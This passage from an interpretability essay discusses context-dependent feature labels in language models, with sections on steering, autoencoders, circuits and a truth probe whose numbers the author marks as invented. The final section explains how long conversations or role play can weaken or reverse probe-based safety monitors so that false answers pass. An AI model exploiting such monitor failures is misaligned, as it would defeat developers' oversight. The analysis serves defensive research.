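So far, "all" is a label for what activates a feature. The second premise concerns the effects of that activation, which can require a different description. In an example from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), texts about business competition activate a feature that makes words about war more likely. Either description alone is incomplete, but together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

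Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways to label a feature. The usual method uses the texts that activate it most. The second uses the words that its direction favours when multiplied by the model's output weights, and the third uses the words whose scores change most when researchers strengthen the feature in 32 random texts. They tested each label in two ways:

- In the input test, a language model wrote some sentences to fit the label and others unrelated to it. The label passed if the matching sentences activated the feature more.
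- In the output test, a judging model saw three sets of generated text, one for the feature in question and two for random features, each produced by strengthening that feature. The label passed if the judge picked the right set.

For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating texts passed the input test 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 and 74 per cent for the two output-based methods. The output-based labels generally did better on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results.

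The researchers also compared activation-based and output-based labels for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using only labels that passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 per cent, the output-based label was a more general version of the activation-based one. For the remaining 13 per cent, the labels had no clear relation.

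In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the words that activate a feature can differ from the words the model writes when that feature is strengthened. One layer-8 feature of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary", but strengthening it did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Moderately strengthening a layer-22 feature made the model write fluent text about hair, although the tokens that activated the feature most were not words for hair.

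Few features scored highly on both counts. The words associated with a feature mostly matched the tokens that activated it in the first half of the network, and the words it made more likely in the last third. In the middle, they often matched neither. Discarding features with little effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three. Liu and Deng found a similar division between early and late features in Llama 3.1 8B.

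A feature's input and output labels can differ without its meaning depending on context. The war feature, for example, may always make words about war more likely when the text is about business competition. Its meaning would depend on context if strengthening the feature promoted "war" in one text and "peace" in another.

Neither output test was designed to detect this. Arad and colleagues calculate their output score from one neutral opening ("In my experience,"), and Gur-Arieh and colleagues use three open-ended prompts. The label based on 32 texts averages over those texts, so opposite effects in different texts could cancel out. A feature can therefore have a good output-based label and still behave differently later in a conversation.

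For S86, the recordings show only what activates the cell.

### Which lessons carry over from the arm-centred cells

A researcher who never varies the preceding text can mislabel a feature, just as an experimenter who never moved the monkey's arm would have mislabelled S86. The distinction between a receptive field that moves and a response that only changes in strength also applies to network features. If a feature has less effect in a new text, normalisation or competition for attention may have reduced its strength without changing its meaning.

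The closest parallel to an arm-centred cell is probably a feature that helps to copy or look something up. Hoang and colleagues call such features "pointer-like" and contrast them with "value-like" features, which are tied to stored information such as a city's country. The description "the word that followed this phrase last time" refers to a different word in each text, just as "near the arm" refers to a different place in each posture.

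Other lessons from neurons do not apply to artificial units. If a monkey's cell responds differently after weeks of practice, the cell may have acquired a new rule. A unit cannot acquire a new rule while the network is in use, so researchers have to explain any change in its response by the text. Researchers can also search for a direction whose meaning seems constant, so its constancy in the contexts they searched is less informative than the same result for a cell they happened to record.

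The high share of arm cells with moving receptive fields does not indicate how many features of a language model depend on context in a comparable way, because the arm cells belong to a brain area that helps guide movement, where a position relative to the arm is useful.

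## How to write and test a context-relative description

The monkey experiments suggest a procedure for finding out whether a neuron or a network feature depends on context:

1. List the context variables that might matter.
2. Vary the stimulus and each context variable independently.
3. Fit five models of the response: fixed, additive, scaled, moving and unrestricted.
4. Compare the models on contexts left out of the fit, with a penalty for length.
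5. Intervene on the feature in each context.
6. Publish the label along with the range of contexts that the tests covered.

### From candidate variables to a label

For an arm cell, the candidate context variables include arm position, gaze and a tool in the hand. For a language-model feature, they include the topic, the instructions and the role the model is playing. If most of the label's errors come from one kind of text, whatever distinguishes that text is also a candidate.

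Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic unless one sometimes changes without the other. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. The stimuli should also include what *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls hard negatives, which are inputs that nearly fit the label but should not activate the feature, such as "coffin" for a coffee feature.

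The first four models come from the arm example, and the unrestricted model has a separate response for every combination of stimulus and context. Suppose an experimenter tests nine cup positions along a line with a robot's gripper at each of five positions, and the feature's tuning curve has three parameters: height, centre and width.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Prediction for a sixth gripper position |
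|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 | The same curve |
| Additive | 7 | The same curve plus an unknown constant |
| Scaled | 7 | The same curve times an unknown factor |
| Moving | 4 | The same curve, moved by $k$ times the gripper's movement |
| Unrestricted | 45 | None |

The experimenter should leave out whole contexts rather than random trials. If each combination has several trials, leaving out a random tenth of all trials still leaves every combination in the fit, so the unrestricted model predicts the left-out trials well. But it can't predict responses at a gripper position that wasn't in the fit. The additive and scaled models need one new number for that position, which the experimenter can estimate from one cup position before testing the prediction at the other eight.

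A penalty for length helps to choose between models that predict about equally well. One simple version is

$$\text{cost} = \text{error on left-out contexts} + \lambda \times \text{numbers fitted},$$

where the experimenter sets $\lambda$ before seeing the results. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a model with 4 numbers and an error of 0.10 costs 0.14, while a model with 12 numbers and an error of 0.08 costs 0.20. For a label in words, one can count conditions instead. For text, a proposed relation such as "true for the role" also takes the place of the moving model.

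These comparisons test what activates the feature, but its effects need a separate test, because Hoang and colleagues found that removing a feature rarely changes the output in a consistent direction. The published label can then describe both what activates the feature and what effects it has. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely".

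For neuron S86, a published label might be: "Objects near the upper arm. Tested with one ball on four paths, two arm positions and three directions of gaze." Readers could then see that the label doesn't cover other postures or a hand holding a tool.

### An invented example: a truth probe

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe that scores answers to yes/no questions is labeled "a higher score means true". A researcher tests it both with no preceding text and after a long conversation in which the model plays a fortune teller. Some questions are generic, such as whether iron is a metal. Others are about the role play's topic, such as whether the lines on a palm show how long someone will live. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's.

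| Question | Context | Number of questions | Average margin | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Empty | 600 | 5 | 98% |
| Generic | Role play | 200 | 4 | 96% |
| Topical | Empty | 150 | 4 | 94% |
| Topical | Role play | 50 | −3 | 10% |

The probe is right on 926 of the 1,000 questions, and the average margin is 4.25. Both figures look good even though the probe is usually wrong in the last row, because that row has only a twentieth of the questions.

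The fixed and additive models wrongly predict a positive margin everywhere, because an added constant cancels out. The scaled model is also wrong for topical questions in the role play. It predicts a margin of 3.2, because role play multiplies the margin for generic questions by 0.8, but the measured margin is −3.

Adding one condition corrects the label: "A higher score means true, except for questions on the topic of a role play, where it means false." The probe's 5 correct answers in the last row become 45, and the total rises to 966. If each row counts equally, accuracy rises from 74.5 to 94.5 per cent.

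The researcher wrote this condition after seeing all four rows, so they still have to test it on new cases. If the model plays an astrologer, the scores should reverse for questions about astrology. The scores should not reverse in a conversation where the model explains the history of palm reading without playing a role. If they do, the reversal depends on the topic of the conversation rather than the role.

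Adding a condition to a label is different from adding examples to a probe's training data. Lampinen and colleagues tried adding examples with opposite-day prompts, and it did not prevent later reversals.

### Separating earlier text from the current token

Some methods build context into the analysis from the start. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard sparse autoencoders make an unrealistic assumption about text. Minimising the training cost is equivalent to finding the most probable feature activations if the sparsity penalty expresses what one expects before seeing the data. Because the penalties for separate tokens add up, the corresponding probabilities multiply:

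$$P(h_1,\dots,h_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\!\big(-\lambda \lVert h_t \rVert_1\big).$$

Here $h_t$ denotes the feature activations at token $t$. With a product like this, the features active at one token carry no information about those active at the next, and the expected number of active features is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues found, however, that real activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at the current token. They also proved that if an autoencoder allows fewer active features than the activations have dimensions, it will sometimes assign different sets of features to nearly identical activations. This fits the earlier finding that a paraphrase can switch off a feature.

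The assumption is only an expectation, which the data can override. Each activation vector already contains information from earlier tokens, so a standard autoencoder can learn a feature that depends on the preceding text. But it cannot separate what is predictable from that text and what the current token adds.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, makes this separation. It writes the activation vector $a_t$ as

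$$a_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t},$$

where the columns of $D$ are feature directions. The predictable part $z_{p,t}$ is a weighted average of features from earlier tokens, and the current activation determines the weights. A sparse autoencoder then describes the remainder as the novel part $z_{n,t}$. Only the novel part has a sparsity penalty, so the predictable part can stay active over long stretches of text. On web text, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as the best standard autoencoder in the comparison.

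The researchers tested what each part captures on several kinds of text:

- In 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and much less so across events. In another set of stories, standard features mostly grouped tokens by word, for example every "and".
- In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers first take it as a noun. The predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, and standard features followed the misleading one.
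- In chats between a user and an assistant, only the predictable part clearly separated the two speakers, although the researchers had trained the method on a version of Gemma without chat training.

A fourth test used relations that existed only in the prompt. The researchers assigned ordinary words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a small network, walked through it at random for 500 steps and gave Gemma the resulting list. After enough steps, the model predicted neighbours of the last word in the network. Its activations took on the network's layout, and only their predictable part fully reproduced it. When the researchers replaced the last word's representation with another word's, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. No other method in the comparison allowed such an edit.

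The usual automatic labelling works on the novel part. The predictable part has many active features at once, and the researchers interpreted it through its overall shape. Temporal Feature Analysis is therefore most useful for the first step of the procedure, where it can reveal that the current event or speaker is worth testing as a context variable. It doesn't test whether a feature's label reverses when that variable changes. The method also assumes that the novel part is independent from token to token, which the researchers acknowledge need not be true. They also acknowledge that the novel part tended to dominate in a deeper layer of a Llama model.

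### Describing one activation at a time

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of a language model trained together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

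Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first taught the verbalizer to summarise the text up to the current token. The descriptions then typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. After the joint training, they explained 60 to 80 per cent.

One investigation shows how such descriptions can suggest a context variable. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in its original language.

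The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed it to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might only have promoted that word. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model then chose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence, because the edit did not name the new answer.

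Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims were more likely to be true when they were about general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the common objection that a verbalizer might reconstruct the nearby text and ignore everything else in the activation. It used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three such models received the same text, the same verbalizer gave three different answers, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a verbalizer and reconstructor can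 usually be reused on lightly retrained versions of their original model.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the descriptions with the text by asking the model Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of the text, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text.

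A description can still identify an activation without explaining what the network does with it, which is the distinction in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Each description also covers only one combination of stimulus and context. To get a context-relative description, a researcher would have to describe the activation for the same question after many different texts, propose a rule connecting the descriptions, and test it on new texts.

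### Circuit graphs for single prompts

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs of single prompts by removing features from the real model. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs are useful but imperfect guides.

The graphs leave out influences on attention, which are sometimes the main step. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the first "Aunt", which made the model attend to that "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

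Generalising from one graph to other prompts is harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. The researchers often group related features by hand to deal with this problem.

Franco and colleagues looked for groups of prompts instead. They used sentences such as "When Anna and Boris went to the shop, Boris gave a drink to", which should end with "Anna". Their 3,000 prompts combined two name orders with 15 wordings, so these two context variables varied independently. They traced a circuit for every prompt that a model completed correctly, then grouped similar circuits.

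In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they depended mainly on the wording. In Gemma 2 2B, they grouped only weakly by either. For each family, the researchers chose the circuit most similar to the others as its representative. "This circuit, when the names come in this order" is a context-relative description, but given the Pythia result, it may not carry over to another model.

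### Evidence for untested contexts

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal |
| Changing activations changes the rate of refusal | The change works under the tested conditions | Whether it works for new jailbreaks |
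| A particular change would have caused refusal on one prompt | The claim about that prompt | Whether it holds for other inputs |

None of the three kinds of evidence automatically extends to new contexts. To extend a result, researchers need to know which differences between the old and new contexts matter. Causal theorists call this problem transportability.

Suppose the invented truth probe's accuracy in each of the four combinations stays the same in a new setting, and only their shares change. The overall accuracy is then the average of the four old accuracies, weighted by the new shares. On a role-play website, for example, 30 per cent of questions might be generic with no preceding text, 20 per cent generic in a role play, 10 per cent topical with no preceding text and 40 per cent topical in a role play. The fixed label's accuracy would then fall from 92.6 to 62 per cent, while the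 label with the added condition would reach 94 per cent. The original average alone is not enough to calculate either figure. The calculation fails if accuracy within a combination also changes, for instance because the website's role plays are much longer.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. Language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately on their strength, so the figure is approximate. The researchers' checklist includes a line for authors to complete, "This applies to: (and not beyond)". The last step of the procedure is to state the same kind of limit for a feature's label.

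### Unlimited contexts and endless exceptions

No set of tests can cover every possible context, because the number of contexts is practically unlimited. With enough exceptions, a context-relative description can also fit any unit.

The first point applies even more strongly to fixed labels, since they are meant to hold in every context, while a context-relative label with a published range is meant to hold only within that range. Contexts may also fall into a manageable number of groups, as the circuits of GPT-2 Small did, but this has to be tested for each model, since the weak grouping in Gemma suggests that it will not always work.

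Testing on left-out contexts mostly addresses the second point, because a mere list of exceptions fails in those contexts. But a researcher who tries enough conditions will eventually find one that passes by luck. If each of 20 useless conditions has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The researcher should therefore set aside a final group of contexts until the label is settled.

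A long list of exceptions sometimes means the unit is a poor choice. *DECODE* describes "feature absorption", in which a feature seems to follow a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature is active instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. These exceptions come from how the dictionary divides up the concept, not from the context, and labelling the related features together would remove them. If no short rule works for the feature or its group, it is accurate to say that researchers have no general description of it yet.

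### When a fixed label is good enough

A fixed label is good enough if people only need to know what the feature responds to, and its preferred stimulus stays the same in the contexts where they will use the label. "Mentions of coffee and related terms" seems to be good enough for short phrases, because Ronge and colleagues found that the feature depended little on the surrounding words. They did not test longer passages. A fixed label can also be useful when a wrong label would do little harm, for instance when someone searches a dictionary for features to study and will test each one anyway.

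Gain modulation can disable a monitor even though it leaves a fixed label correct, because a monitor usually raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for dangerous instructions has an activation of 3 in a short prompt, and the threshold is 2. If a long conversation halves the activation to 1.5, the monitor raises no alarm, although the feature still responds to the same thing.

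A reversal is worse. Lampinen and colleagues consider a monitor that interrupts a conversation when the model represents its own statement as false, and warn that it would misclassify statements in some contexts. If the monitor in the invented example compared the score of the model's answer with the score of the opposite answer, it would let through about nine in ten false answers and interrupt about nine in ten true ones on topical questions in the role play.

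Users also choose the context, so someone who wants false answers to pass can start a role play every time. The probe's accuracy for that person is then 10 per cent, whatever it was on the test questions. Adding the condition to the monitor helps only if it can detect a role play and its topic. If it detects 80 per cent of them, accuracy across all such cases rises from 10 to 74 per cent. For conversations outside the published range, the monitor's score has no established meaning, so the developer should use another check, such as a human reviewer.
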